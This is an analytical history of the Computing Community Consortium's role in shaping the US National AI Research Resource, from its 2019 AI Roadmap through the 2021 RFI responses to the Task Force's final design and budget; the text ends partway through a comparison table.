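# The Computing Community Consortium's Advocacy for the National AI Research Resource

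## The 2019 roadmap and the origin of the national resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned US infrastructure of computing, data, software and training for AI researchers and students. In January 2021, Congress defined it as a system that gives researchers and students in all scientific fields access to computing power, datasets held in the same place, educational tools and user support. That definition is now in the U.S. Code section *National AI Research Resource Task Force* (2020). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, has run a pilot since January 2024. MacKenzie reports in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* that the House science committee has voted 29–0 for a bill to make the resource permanent.

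The plan responds to a complaint that university researchers had fallen far behind companies in both computing and data. John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, the directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), wrote in *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that Google had used nearly $1.5 million of computing to train a single chatbot, Meena. Few companies could afford that for one project, and academic groups certainly could not. Companies and government agencies also controlled most of the large datasets. Researchers were leaving universities as well. In 2011, people with new AI doctorates were about as likely to enter academia as industry. Ten years later, according to *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), two thirds went to industry and fewer than a quarter to academia.

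The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) took up the problem in 2018. CCC is a committee of the Computing Research Association (CRA) that gathers researchers' views on long-range research and presents them to funders. Another CRA committee, CRA-Industry (CRA-I), convenes companies on computing research. CCC's partner in its AI work was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. NSF funds CCC and later co-chaired the federal Task Force that designed the NAIRR, which makes CCC's influence harder to judge. In September 2021, CCC, CRA-Industry and AAAI jointly answered the Task Force's first request for information (RFI), a set of questions that an agency publishes to collect outside advice and that anyone may answer in writing.

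### The National AI Infrastructure

CCC had its earlier robotics roadmap in mind as a precedent. That roadmap had led to the National Robotics Initiative, according to the slides *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Gil, Selman and colleagues, 2019). In the summer of 2018, CCC decided that AI should have a roadmap too and enlisted AAAI, according to *CCC @ AAAS 2020* (Douglas, 2020). Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Bart Selman of Cornell led the work. Three workshops followed between November 2018 and January 2019, on integrated intelligence, interaction between people and machines, and machine learning. Li chaired the machine learning workshop with Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University.

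The proposal grew over time. At a town hall during AAAI's conference in January 2019, Gil and colleagues recommended an "Open National AI Platform", a shared system of hardware, data, software, services and people. Their examples of its contents began with a knowledge network, data repositories and environments for reproducible experiments, followed by computing and cloud resources. This version looks most like the NAIRR. By March, Gil and Selman (2019) were describing the platform as the first of four parts of a "National AI Infrastructure". The other parts included large research centers and laboratories that had not appeared on the January slides.

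Gil, Selman and colleagues published the final version in August 2019 as *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, or the AI Roadmap for short. It kept the four parts: open AI platforms and resources, community-driven challenges, national AI research centers, and mission-driven AI laboratories.

The platforms would offer data, software, knowledge bases, computing, storage and cloud services, and also physical facilities such as homes and hospitals fitted with sensors. In the full recommendations, which the Computing Research Association published, Gil, Selman and colleagues asked that every shared component have three attributes:

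- **AI-ready:** a researcher can use it with reasonable effort. That may take services that prepare the data, or a link between a dataset and the computers on which people test algorithms. Government data often failed here, because agencies published it in poorly documented formats.
- **Open:** it carries a standard open license, so that anyone can inspect it, and can reuse and extend it within the license's terms. Some of these licenses restrict commercial use. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which has built language datasets since 1992, was a counterexample because its licenses are closed.
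- **Composable:** it fits together with other components through common standards and programming interfaces, so that researchers can build larger systems out of parts from different groups.

Gil, Selman and colleagues gave computing little space in this part of the plan and no section of its own. They described at length each of the resources they considered high priorities: data repositories, software, frameworks for integrating software, testbeds and an open knowledge network. The network would be a public counterpart to proprietary collections such as Google's Knowledge Graph, which then held about 1 billion entities and 70 billion statements about them.

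The challenges would be long-running competitions whose rules the competitors would write and revise. Gil, Selman and colleagues thought one-off prizes produce narrow solutions. They preferred the model of RoboCup, a robot soccer federation in which elected committees of participants update the rules as the research advances.

Most of the people and all of the stated costs belong to the centers and laboratories. A center would bring several universities together on one long-term theme, such as trustworthy AI. A laboratory would be a working site, for example an "AI-ready" hospital or school, where researchers could collect data and test systems on real problems. The Computing Research Association text gives these minimum resources for each:

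| | Research center | Mission-driven laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 100 full-time faculty | 50 permanent AI researchers |
| Visitors | 50 visiting fellows | 50 visitors from the centers |
| AI engineers | 200 | 100–200 |
| Students | 500 | no figure |
| Domain experts and staff | no figure | 100 |
| Total | 850 | 300–400 |
| Funding | about $100 million a year for at least 10 years | about $100 million a year for several decades, with a separate operating budget |

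A center's $100 million a year comes to roughly $118,000 for each of its 850 people, and that must cover pay for faculty, engineers and students as well as computing. "Computing and infrastructure support" is the last item on the list of a center's resources, with no amount beside it. So access to computing was one part of a plan that was mainly about building and staffing institutions.

No AI center of this size existed in American academia. The largest center the roadmap cited for comparison, a National Security Agency-funded language research center at the University of Maryland, had about 60 researchers and 70 visitors. For the laboratories, Gil, Selman and colleagues had to look to other sciences for comparisons, such as SLAC, the particle physics laboratory at Stanford, which had more than 1,500 researchers, staff and visitors and a budget above $430 million a year. They did not specify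 how many centers or laboratories the country needed, so the plan has no total cost, though a single center would cost $1 billion over its first decade. In slides from May 2019, Gil and Selman compared this kind of spending with the Hubble telescope ($1.5 billion) and the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion), and called investment in AI "low-risk high-return" without estimating the return.

The AI Roadmap also covered training, from school curricula to worker retraining, and asked for more money for existing grant programs. Gil and colleagues said explicitly that the new institutions must not come at those programs' expense.

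### From the roadmap to the Task Force

Two other proposals were closer to what Congress eventually ordered. Stanford HAI began campaigning for a "National Research Cloud" in 2019 and organized the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to support a joint letter to the President and Congress. HAI held the letter back when the pandemic began, and Etchemendy and Li made the case publicly on March 28, 2020. Their proposal would give academics affordable computing, government datasets in a secure cloud, and expert help. A task force from academia, government and industry would set it up. The proposal did not include new research centers or model hospitals.

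The other proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created to advise on AI and defense. Its interim report of November 2019 mentioned "untapped opportunities" for a nationwide infrastructure for AI research, according to Wright's *Policymakers Stress Urgent Need for U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published the following March, described a divide between "haves" in the private sector and "have nots" in academia. The commissioners asked Congress for a task force under NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot of what they called the National AI Research Resource. That sum was a quarter of the annual funding that the AI Roadmap proposed for a single center.

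On June 4, 2020, Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, and Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a Senate companion the same day. The sponsors cited NSCAI's March recommendations as one of their original motivations, according to LexBlog's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2020). Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* reported that more than 20 technology companies and universities backed the bill and that the House Armed Services Committee had adopted it in an amendment to the annual defense policy bill.

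CRA's main interest was the House science committee's National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (HR 6216), a broader bill on federal AI research. CRA endorsed it, and the House added it to the same defense bill in July. The Senate's defense bill had nothing equivalent, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether to keep the Act. CRA and AAAI, among others, signed ASME's *Letter in Support of National AI Research Initiative*, which urged the negotiators to keep it. They did, and the defense bill became law on January 1, 2021. The part known as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 provides for the Task Force in section 5106 and a program of National AI Research Institutes in section 5201.

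Congress told the Task Force to investigate whether a NAIRR was feasible and advisable, and to propose a roadmap for creating and sustaining one. Under the U.S. Code section, that roadmap had to cover:

- goals and measures of success
- ownership and governance
- the computing, data, staff and tools that the resource would need
- barriers to the use of government datasets
- security, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
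- long-term funding, including partnerships with companies

An interim report was due within 12 months of the appointments and a final report six months after that. The section provides no money for NSCAI's pilot.

The law called for 12 members, four each from government, higher education and private organizations. The White House and NSF announced them on June 10, 2021. Lynne Parker of OSTP and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF co-chaired the group, and Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology held the other government seats. The university members were Li, Julia Lane of New York University, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione of the University of Texas at Austin. The remaining four were Daniela Braga of DefinedCrowd, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Moore of Google,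 and Mark Dean, who had retired from IBM and the University of Tennessee.

### Whose idea was it?

On the day of the announcement, the Computing Community Consortium (2021) wrote that it and CRA had "provided significant input to policymakers drafting provisions" for the Act. In the same post, it noted that Li, now on the Task Force, had co-organized the roadmap workshops.

This is plausible for the Act as a whole. Almost a year earlier, the Computing Research Association's *Update on AI Bills in Congress* (2020) had described HR 6216 as "heavily influenced and informed by" CCC's work and the AI Roadmap. CCC is the association's own committee, so the description is consistent with the claim but gives it little independent support. The research institutes are better evidence of CCC's influence. Douglas reports that NSF cited the AI Roadmap in its 2019 call for proposals for National AI Research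 Institutes, and describes national institutes as "a cornerstone" of the roadmap's recommendations, with the open platforms added afterwards. If CCC's input shows anywhere in the Act, it is probably in the section on institutes.

The wording of the Task Force section shows that it has a different source. NSCAI's memo and the statute both describe "compute resources, co-located with" AI-ready data. Both also call for "resident data engineering and curation expertise", a "user interface portal", and a governance model to "establish strategic direction, make programmatic decisions, and manage the allocation of resources". Overlap this close means that either the drafters worked from NSCAI's text or both texts had a common source. The AI Roadmap also uses "AI-ready", but nothing else in its recommendations closely resembles these phrases, and Gil, Selman and colleagues never proposed a task force.

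CCC could still have influenced NSCAI. The commission's files, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained and published in 2020, included the January 2019 slides, the March summary and the May slides. So the commission had CCC's proposal, but that does not show that anyone there used it. In a footnote to its NAIRR recommendation, NSCAI acknowledged "a similar proposal" but named the Stanford campaign, not the AI Roadmap. It cited CRA elsewhere in the chapter for figures on faculty hiring.

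Stanford makes the strongest claim to credit. Ho and colleagues write that HAI "originated the proposal" for the research cloud with 21 other universities. They also disclose that Stanford lobbied for the Task Force Act and that one of them, Russell Wald, built the coalition behind it. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) likewise credits Li and Etchemendy with first proposing the cloud, in 2019. Stanford's claim holds up well for the research cloud and the campaign for a task force, but it is weaker for the general idea of shared national computing for AI research, because CCC and AAAI had shown their platform to a conference audience in January 2019. By November 2020 that idea was widely shared, including within the executive branch. An executive order of February 2019 had directed agencies to improve researchers' access to federal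 data, models and computing, and in November 2020 a White House subcommittee recommended pilot projects with commercial clouds, as Wright (2020) reported.

Li's seat on the Task Force is weak evidence of the CCC's influence. She had chaired a CCC workshop, but she had also led the Stanford campaign, which was far more recent and concerned the very resource the Task Force had to design. One could equally cite the seat of Andrew Moore, an NSCAI commissioner, as evidence of NSCAI's influence.

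## The 2021 joint response to the Task Force

On July 23, 2021, six weeks after the Task Force was announced, OSTP and NSF asked the public how to design the NAIRR. *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021), their notice in the Federal Register, listed the nine elements that Congress wanted in the Task Force's roadmap, lettered A to I, and contained six questions. The first was about options for any of the nine elements. The others were about which services to prioritize, how the NAIRR could reinforce ethical research, which building blocks already existed, what role public-private partnerships should play, and what might limit the NAIRR's ability to "democratize" access to AI research. Each person or institution could send one response of up to 10 pages.

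Responses were first due September 1. FedScoop's *National AI Research Resource Task Force seeks more 'diverse' public responses* reported that a few people expected to respond wanted more time because the questions were in-depth and people had summer vacations planned. OSTP and NSF extended the deadline to October 1 in a second notice, the Federal Register's *Office of Science and Technology Policy August 2021* (2021).

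OSTP and NSF received 84 responses and published them in a single volume, *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). Respondents included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Anthropic, national laboratories, universities and civil liberties groups. Some respondents made the same suggestions, so a match between one response and the Task Force's eventual plan is weak evidence that the response had any effect.

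CCC, CRA-Industry and AAAI answered together. Their joint response had eight authors:

- for CCC, its chair, Liz Bradley of the University of Colorado Boulder, with Ann Schwartz and Helen Wright
- for CRA-Industry, Chris Ramming of the software company VMware
- for AAAI, its president, Bart Selman of Cornell University
- listed with a university only, Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University and William Gropp of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign

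*Response to Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (Bradley, Bliss and colleagues, 2021) drew on the discussions behind the AI Roadmap and on conversations within CRA-Industry, which was then new. Selman had co-led the AI Roadmap, and Bradley had worked on it. The Roadmap and CRA-Industry groups had different concerns, so the document is uneven.

### What the authors proposed

The most ambitious proposal came from the AI Roadmap. Bradley and colleagues wanted to place AI research inside working institutions, such as an "AI-ready research hospital" where AI researchers from around the country would work with clinicians, mostly remotely. They also suggested a shared facility for automated experiments on new materials and another for developing assisted-living robots. They argued that static datasets "can only provide a starting point". In active learning, the AI system chooses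 each experiment after analyzing the last one, so nobody can assemble the data in advance.

This argument is good when applied to robots and laboratory automation, but weaker for language models, which were already improving quickly through training on large fixed collections of text. The proposal also went beyond the resource Congress had defined. Bradley and colleagues acknowledged that they were recommending "a broader perspective".

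Data for AI research is spread across commercial clouds, national facilities and universities around the country. The joint response recommended adequate computing near the data, which meant the NAIRR would need many sites. It argued that this would have little disadvantage, because few research jobs need all of a system's processors working closely together at once. Researchers with such jobs could use the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers through an existing program called INCITE. With several sites, some public and some private, the NAIRR could also offer more kinds of hardware and update them more often.

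They recommended running the sites as one service through a "virtual organization" modelled on NSF's Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment (XSEDE). XSEDE had connected researchers to supercomputers at institutions around the country since 2011, according to NCSA, the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. It handled requests and supported users, while NSF paid for the machines through other grants.

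XSEDE ended on August 31, 2022, and its successor, ACCESS, started the next day (NSF, *Dear Colleague Letter*, 2022). ACCESS divides the work among five separately managed teams, which handle allocations, user support, operations, monitoring and technology translation (NSF, *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem*). *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) explains how researchers use it. A small exploratory project needs only an abstract, while the largest projects need a 10-page proposal and a panel review. Approved projects receive credits, which researchers exchange for time on a particular machine. In 2024 a typical project took about nine days from the request to the first use of a machine, whereas review and processing alone take six to eight weeks in the NAIRR pilot.

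Bradley and colleagues cited the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium as an example of XSEDE's flexibility. Government agencies, companies and universities formed the consortium in March 2020 to give researchers working on the virus free computing time. XSEDE had a key role in managing proposal review and machine allocation. According to NSF, the first proposal arrived two days after the March 22 launch and the hundredth by May 9, and the consortium had 42 members. NSF concluded that a standing system for reviewing proposals and coordinating providers is critical. The episode supports the claim that such an organization can add commercial clouds and national laboratories quickly, but XSEDE's 11 years of operation are better evidence that the model lasts.

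Gropp, a co-author, had an institutional interest in this advice, since NCSA belongs to his university and later reported winning more than $20 million from NSF for its part in ACCESS. Still, the model had a good record, and Bradley and colleagues did identify a weakness in it. XSEDE provided only support services, while hardware and software depended on separate NSF competitions. The group wanted the NAIRR to have regular, planned investment in both.

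The response also asked for decade-long funding commitments, to give research stability and continuity. It proposed that a small core of partners work with a large network of universities, national laboratories and companies, much like the research centers in the AI Roadmap. NSF has so far committed $35 million over five years, half the requested period, to an operations center that coordinates the NAIRR (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

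On data, the authors noted that academics lacked datasets of the quality that companies had, often because the data was confidential. They suggested three techniques that let people use confidential data without seeing all of it:

- **Secure multi-party computation:** several data holders compute a joint result, such as an average across hospitals, without showing one another their records.
- **Homomorphic encryption:** a computer works on encrypted data and produces an encrypted result, which only the holder of the key can read.
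- **Trusted execution environments:** a protected area of a processor shields data and code from the rest of the machine, including its operator.

The joint response also said that any restrictions on a dataset should cover what researchers derive from it, including algorithms and results. A trained AI model, for example, can reveal some of its training data. Combining datasets and software from many groups could also introduce security flaws or biases, so the response suggested checking software before researchers share it, as app stores do. Stanford HAI was more cautious about technical privacy measures in its own submission to OSTP and NSF. It called them useful but "no panacea", and said they should not replace policies on who may have access.

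Another security proposal was a "sandbox" for adversarial AI research, an isolated environment where researchers could attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Bradley and colleagues wanted ethical and security restrictions on this work, and possibly an assessment of its implications for national security. They did not specify who would set the restrictions or decide which experiments were too dangerous.

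Bradley and colleagues recommended building on CloudBank, a service that helps academics use commercial clouds. NSF had awarded $5 million over five years for it, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's *UC San Diego, UC Berkeley, U Washington Announce 'CloudBank' Award* (2019). CloudBank gives researchers one portal for their cloud accounts, pays the providers' monthly bills and lets users monitor their spending. Bradley and colleagues thought the largest cloud companies could contribute to such a service or subsidize lower prices.

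The joint response also called for letting researchers use several clouds or combine a cloud with local machines. This would keep the government from depending on a single supplier and make it easier to follow rules about where data may be stored. Local machines can also be cheaper or respond faster.

The Task Force would already have known about CloudBank before CCC mentioned it, because one of its members, Michael Norman, headed the project (Dillon, 2025, *UC San Diego Leads $20M Grant to Provide Commercial Cloud Resources*). Stanford HAI also recommended expanding CloudBank.

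### What the response left out

OSTP and NSF let respondents choose which elements to address, so the response did not have to cover them all. But several of the elements it omitted concern decisions the Task Force had to make.

Element A called for goals and metrics for success. Bradley and colleagues offered the themes of the three AI Roadmap workshops but proposed no metrics. Accenture, a consulting company, suggested several in its submission to OSTP and NSF, including the amount of data newly available to researchers and the number and diversity of new users of the computing resources.

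The response skipped elements C and I. According to the Federal Register, C was the model for governance and oversight, including how to allocate resources, and I was the parameters for establishing and sustaining the NAIRR, including the roles and responsibilities of federal agencies. The XSEDE example covers part of C, because XSEDE had a working process for allocating computer time, but it does not settle who would decide, for instance, how much of the budget should go to an AI-ready hospital and how much to processors. The response also did not name an agency to run the NAIRR, as element B requested, though its admiration for NSF's programs is clear.

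Bradley and colleagues also gave a thin answer to Element E, which covered barriers to using government datasets and ways to overcome them. They replied that access was a problem for all kinds of data and recommended open platforms. Stanford HAI proposed encouraging agencies to share valuable data by letting them use the NAIRR's computers in return. It also proposed tiers of access, with public data open to researchers by default and a separate application for more sensitive data.

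Element H was a plan for sustaining the NAIRR, "including through Federal funding and partnerships with the private sector". For this element, the joint response discussed workforce training through adult education, online courses, and programs to attract high school and undergraduate students to AI. Training is relevant because the NAIRR would need skilled staff and users, but it would not fund the computers.

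The joint response has no budget either. Bradley and colleagues recommended "something similar" to the AI Roadmap's research centers but left out the Roadmap's figure of about $100 million a year for each center. At that rate, ten centers would cost $1 billion a year. FedScoop had reported in August that the Task Force's plan must not cost billions of dollars, so a cost estimate would have shown whether the proposal was realistic.

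OSTP and NSF had asked what the NAIRR itself could do about ethics. The joint response mostly described how AI systems should behave, saying they should follow human values, explain their reasoning and make their uncertainty clear. Stanford HAI answered more directly, proposing ethics impact statements from researchers who wanted restricted data or extra computing, and a review process for alleged violations by anyone else.

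Length may explain some of the gaps. OSTP and NSF considered only the first 10 pages of each response, and CCC's posted copy runs to 11 numbered pages. If the submitted version had the same layout, the agencies did not consider the last page, which contains the conclusion and an argument that commercial clouds make access to computing more equal.

### Commercial clouds or public computing?

Bradley and colleagues ranked open AI platforms first among the NAIRR's services. Academics, companies and government would contribute datasets, software and testbeds to a shared collection that all of them could use, so research groups would no longer have to collect the same data or build the same tools separately. Bradley and colleagues also wrote that commercial clouds had capabilities that "could not be rivalled by government-funded alternatives", and that the government should consider other strategies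 "to avoid wasteful investment".

These positions are partly compatible, because "open" in the AI Roadmap mainly describes a component's license, and an openly licensed dataset remains open on a company's servers. The authors' own request for regular public investment in hardware creates a sharper conflict. If the government cannot rival commercial clouds, it is unclear which hardware it should buy. They may have meant specialized or experimental machines that the clouds lack, but they did not say so.

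The claim about clouds also has little support in the document. Bradley and colleagues attributed it to a recent CRA-Industry roundtable, but their link leads to the Computing Research Association's *Upcoming CRA-Industry Roundtable Events* (2021), which announces future events. It lists obstacles for academic users of the cloud, including uncertain costs after the initial free credits run out and the inability to "look under the hood".

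They probably meant the roundtable of September 2021. According to Wright, the panelists overwhelmingly agreed that commercial clouds were good for computing research. Three of the five worked for Google, IBM or Microsoft, which all sell cloud services. A fourth, Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington, made much the same case, saying that "nothing that we can build ourselves" would be as scalable or as easy to share. The view was not confined to vendors, but a panel made up mostly of their employees is poor evidence that public computing would be wasteful.

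There is a better case for commercial clouds than the one made at the roundtable. Providers replace their hardware continually, and a user can rent many machines for a week and then stop paying. Bradley and colleagues argued that this helps poorer institutions most, because a college that could never afford its own computing center can rent the latest machines at once and "leapfrog" wealthier universities. Someone still has to pay for the rentals, so their argument depends heavily on CloudBank and subsidized prices.

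Two research institutes, New York University's AI Now Institute and Data & Society, reached the opposite conclusion from almost the same premise. In their submission to OSTP and NSF, they agreed that nobody could soon build large-scale AI computing independently of the big technology companies. They argued that the NAIRR would therefore have to license it from those companies, and that public money would "entrench, rather than challenge, corporate control over the AI field". They urged the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure altogether.

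The two institutes' best argument is that cloud companies supply both processors and the software tools and environments that determine how people do AI research. A national program on these companies' platforms would therefore train a generation of researchers to depend on them, which would make it harder for the government to regulate them. The institutes proposed spending the money on scholarships, on social research into AI's effects and on ways for affected communities to influence how AI is used. The weakness of this plan is that academics would still lack the computing for the independent scrutiny of large AI systems that the institutes wanted.

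Stanford HAI rejected the premise and submitted the executive summary of the report by Ho and colleagues, which treats the question as a choice between making and buying. On hardware costs alone, owning computers is cheaper when demand is nearly continuous, because a purchased machine costs almost as much idle as busy, while cloud customers pay for the hours they use. The federal government already had experience with large computing systems, which contractors typically built and national laboratories operated. The commercial cloud's advantages were that researchers knew its software well and providers could expand capacity quickly. Stanford HAI recommended subsidizing cloud computing to start quickly and piloting publicly owned infrastructure to see whether it could provide similar resources in the long run.

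This was more favorable to public computing than Stanford HAI's earlier position. AI Now and Data & Society quoted HAI's director, John Etchemendy, as telling *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. But obsolescence is mainly a problem for a facility that buys its machines once, so the planned investment that Bradley and colleagues wanted would deal with much of it.

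Stanford HAI's submission has the best answer of the three. Bradley and colleagues were probably right that a public system could not match the scale and software of the largest clouds, but they did not compare costs, which is necessary to judge whether public investment would be wasteful. A national resource with a queue of researchers would keep its machines busy, which is when ownership is cheapest. Universities had also not moved to the cloud as readily as the roundtable might suggest. Geva, Chalker and colleagues (2021) found in *Results from a second longitudinal survey of academic research computing* that academic computing still relied largely on local machines and had adopted commercial clouds more slowly than the private sector.

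CRA-Industry continued to favor the cloud. Participants in its 2022 workshop concluded that "public clouds should be leveraged", according to the Computing Research Association's *Best Practices on Using the Cloud for Computing Research Workshop* (2022). In Wright's summary, they also recommended research on local clouds and on combinations of several clouds.

NSF has since funded both cloud and on-premises computing. In 2025 it awarded $20 million for a second phase of CloudBank, to support about 500 projects a year, and described this as a complement to its on-premises computing programs. HigherGov's *CloudBank 2* lists the commitment as $37 million as of June 2026. ACCESS (2026) lists CloudBank's providers as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the same four companies that AI Now and Data & Society named in their warning about dependence.

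## Later input and what the Task Force recommended

On October 25, 2021, OSTP and NSF announced that they had posted the responses to the first RFI, and the Task Force held its third public meeting. One of the ten outside speakers was Ian Foster of Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, a member of CCC's council. The Task Force had invited him to speak about a CCC white paper on research computing, according to *Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force Meeting* (Wright, 2021).

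### The National Discovery Cloud

Foster, Lopresti and colleagues (2021), in *A National Discovery Cloud*, argued that cloud computing, machine learning on very large datasets, and computer simulation had changed how research works. Cloud platforms let a small group build a service in weeks and offer it to thousands of institutions, which would have taken a huge engineering effort 20 years earlier. Simulation lets engineers design aircraft without extensive flight tests. Foster and colleagues expected the three to merge. A team looking for an energy-efficient material, for example, might use a cloud service to search a large dataset that AI-guided simulations had produced.

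Federal supercomputers offered American researchers powerful simulation, but served only small communities. Datasets ready for AI were scarce. Anyone with a credit card could rent commercial cloud computing, but there was little coordination to build it into services for researchers nationwide. The National Discovery Cloud would supply large reference datasets, computing, storage, networks, training and a platform on which researchers could build services for one another. It would also connect to supercomputers and automated laboratories.

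The National Discovery Cloud was deliberately broader than an AI resource, and a chemist who runs simulations without any AI could also use it. Foster and colleagues contrasted it with the "national research cloud" of the Stanford campaign. They described Stanford's idea as a large investment in AI supercomputers to help academics compete with companies like Facebook and Google. They agreed that academics needed better access to such machines, but thought US leadership required "far more than enabling big computations by a few". The contrast was a little unfair to Stanford, whose proposal also included government data and expert help.

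Foster and colleagues were more cautious about commercial clouds than the joint response that followed, although William Gropp co-wrote both. They saw great efficiencies in using the billions that cloud companies had already invested. But a commercial cloud hides the hardware from its users, and the provider may have to forbid experiments on that hardware for security reasons. They warned that relying on such clouds could therefore "stunt whole lines of computing research". The government could instead fund its own centers, or pay a company to run a cloud inside one. They thought that one arrangement might not suit everyone and that the country might need two or more. They also warned that giving many more researchers AI computing could greatly increase the field's energy use. They did not estimate a cost or propose an agency to run the system.

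Foster's talk came too late to shape one of the main decisions about computing. According to the White House's *Readout of the Third National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021), members agreed in the opening session that the NAIRR should "federate" computing resources, or link separately run systems, both cloud and on-premises. The outside panels spoke afterward, mainly about data, testbeds, portals and training. The opening discussion built on ideas from speakers at the July and August meetings, who included staff of NSF, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The white paper was already public, so members could have read it beforehand, but the White House did not mention it in the readout.

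### The interim report and the missing response

The NAIRR Task Force sent its interim report to the President and Congress in May 2022, after seven public meetings and discussions with 39 experts. It proposed a federated system that researchers would reach through one portal. The system would include commercial and on-premises computing, data, training, and testbeds for trying out AI systems. Several federal agencies would pay for it, and an independent organization outside government would manage it under a board of governors. Some resources would be free and others would have a fee. An ethics process would vet the resources and the research that used them. The Task Force had not yet decided whether to include confidential data.

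OSTP and NSF issued a second RFI on May 25, asking how to carry out these recommendations. They accepted comments until June 30 and scheduled a public listening session for June 23. The comments were to inform the final report, which the agencies expected in December, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2022).

It is unclear what happened to CCC's response to this RFI. *CCC Responds to the Community*, the Computing Community Consortium's list of its submissions to government, includes a response, as do the Consortium's *2022 Highlights*. Two later blog posts link to it, including Hunter's *The CCC Responds to OSTP's Request for Information on National Priorities* (2023). But neither CCC nor CRA appears in the government's compilation, OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). OSTP and NSF wrote that the compilation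 contains 23 responses, but its table of contents has 24 entries, including Anthropic, IBM, Hugging Face, Stanford HAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

CCC's descriptions of its 2022 response include what the agencies asked but not what CCC answered, whereas Wright had published excerpts from the joint response on CCC's blog. CCC's pages are good evidence that it wrote a response in 2022, but they do not establish that OSTP and NSF received or considered it.

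The 2022 response could not have been the source of anything already in the interim report, including the federated design, the use of commercial clouds, the testbeds and the training materials. It could only have affected decisions the Task Force made later. In October 2022, members were still working on the lead agency, security requirements, data resources and the timetable, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022).

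### The final design

In January 2023, the Task Force published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, and concluded that the NAIRR was feasible and advisable. It kept the four goals from the interim report: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI.

The main users would be researchers, teachers and students at US universities, nonprofits and government agencies, and small businesses that hold certain federal research awards. Other companies could have limited access for research in the public interest. The Task Force also welcomed people who apply AI to other fields, but described them as "also furthering AI itself". The NAIRR therefore remained much narrower than the National Discovery Cloud.

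Authority over the NAIRR would be divided among several bodies:

- **Administrative home:** one agency would fund and oversee the core operations through an office of 8 to 10 federal staff. A majority of the Task Force recommended NSF, citing its ties to researchers and its experience in funding shared computing.
- **Steering Committee:** senior officials from the agencies involved in AI research would set the strategy and choose which resources to include. The director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office would chair it.
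- **Operating Entity:** an organization outside government would run the portal, manage requests for computing time and support users. Four advisory boards would cover science, technology, ethics and users' needs.
- **Resource providers:** universities, national laboratories and companies would run the computers and host the data, under contracts or awards from individual agencies or groups of them.

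The Task Force rejected giving a single agency full control because that agency would probably favor its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies support, even though responsibility would have been clearer. It modeled its plan on large physics facilities such as synchrotrons, where one agency looks after the core facility and others help pay for the experimental stations.

Through the portal, a researcher would sign on once, search catalogs of data and testbeds, submit computing jobs and track spending. A teacher who needed about $1,000 of computing for a class would get an answer in less than two weeks. Larger research projects would go to quarterly review panels. Agencies could also include NAIRR credits in their own research grants.

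The Task Force had by now decided to accommodate confidential data. It divided the system into NAIRR-Open, for ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure, for legally protected information such as health records. Both would follow the "Five Safes", a framework that covers projects, people, the computing environment, data, and the results that leave the system.

The plan had four phases. In the first, Congress would authorize and fund the NAIRR, and the agencies would set up the committee and select the Operating Entity. In the second, the Operating Entity would build the portal while the agencies selected the resource providers. Initial service would begin in the third phase, and the fourth would be steady operation, with regular updates to the resources. The Task Force also described an optional pilot that could start in parallel and give researchers something to use sooner.

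The estimated cost was $2.6 billion over six years, even though FedScoop had reported in 2021 that the plan must not cost billions. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three installments of $750 million, two years apart. Each set of resources would last six years, so newer machines would always be running alongside older ones. The Operating Entity would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million. The total averages about $433 million a year, slightly more than the cost of four of the research centers proposed in the AI Roadmap.

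### How CCC's requests fared

The joint response is the fullest statement of what CCC wanted from the NAIRR. The table compares its main requests with the Task Force's final design.

| Request by Bradley and colleagues | Task Force's final design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many computing sites, placed near the data and run as one service | Separate providers linked by one portal and one Operating Entity, with data and computing together where possible | Adopted |
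| Regular, planned investment in hardware and software | $750 million for new resources every two years | Adopted |
| Funding commitments of a decade | A budget for the first six years, then continuing operation without a stated budget | Partly adopted |
| Open data and software from universities, companies and government | Catalogs of open data, and open-source release of most software developed with federal money | Adopted |
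| Shared testbeds | Testbeds among the main types of resource | Adopted |
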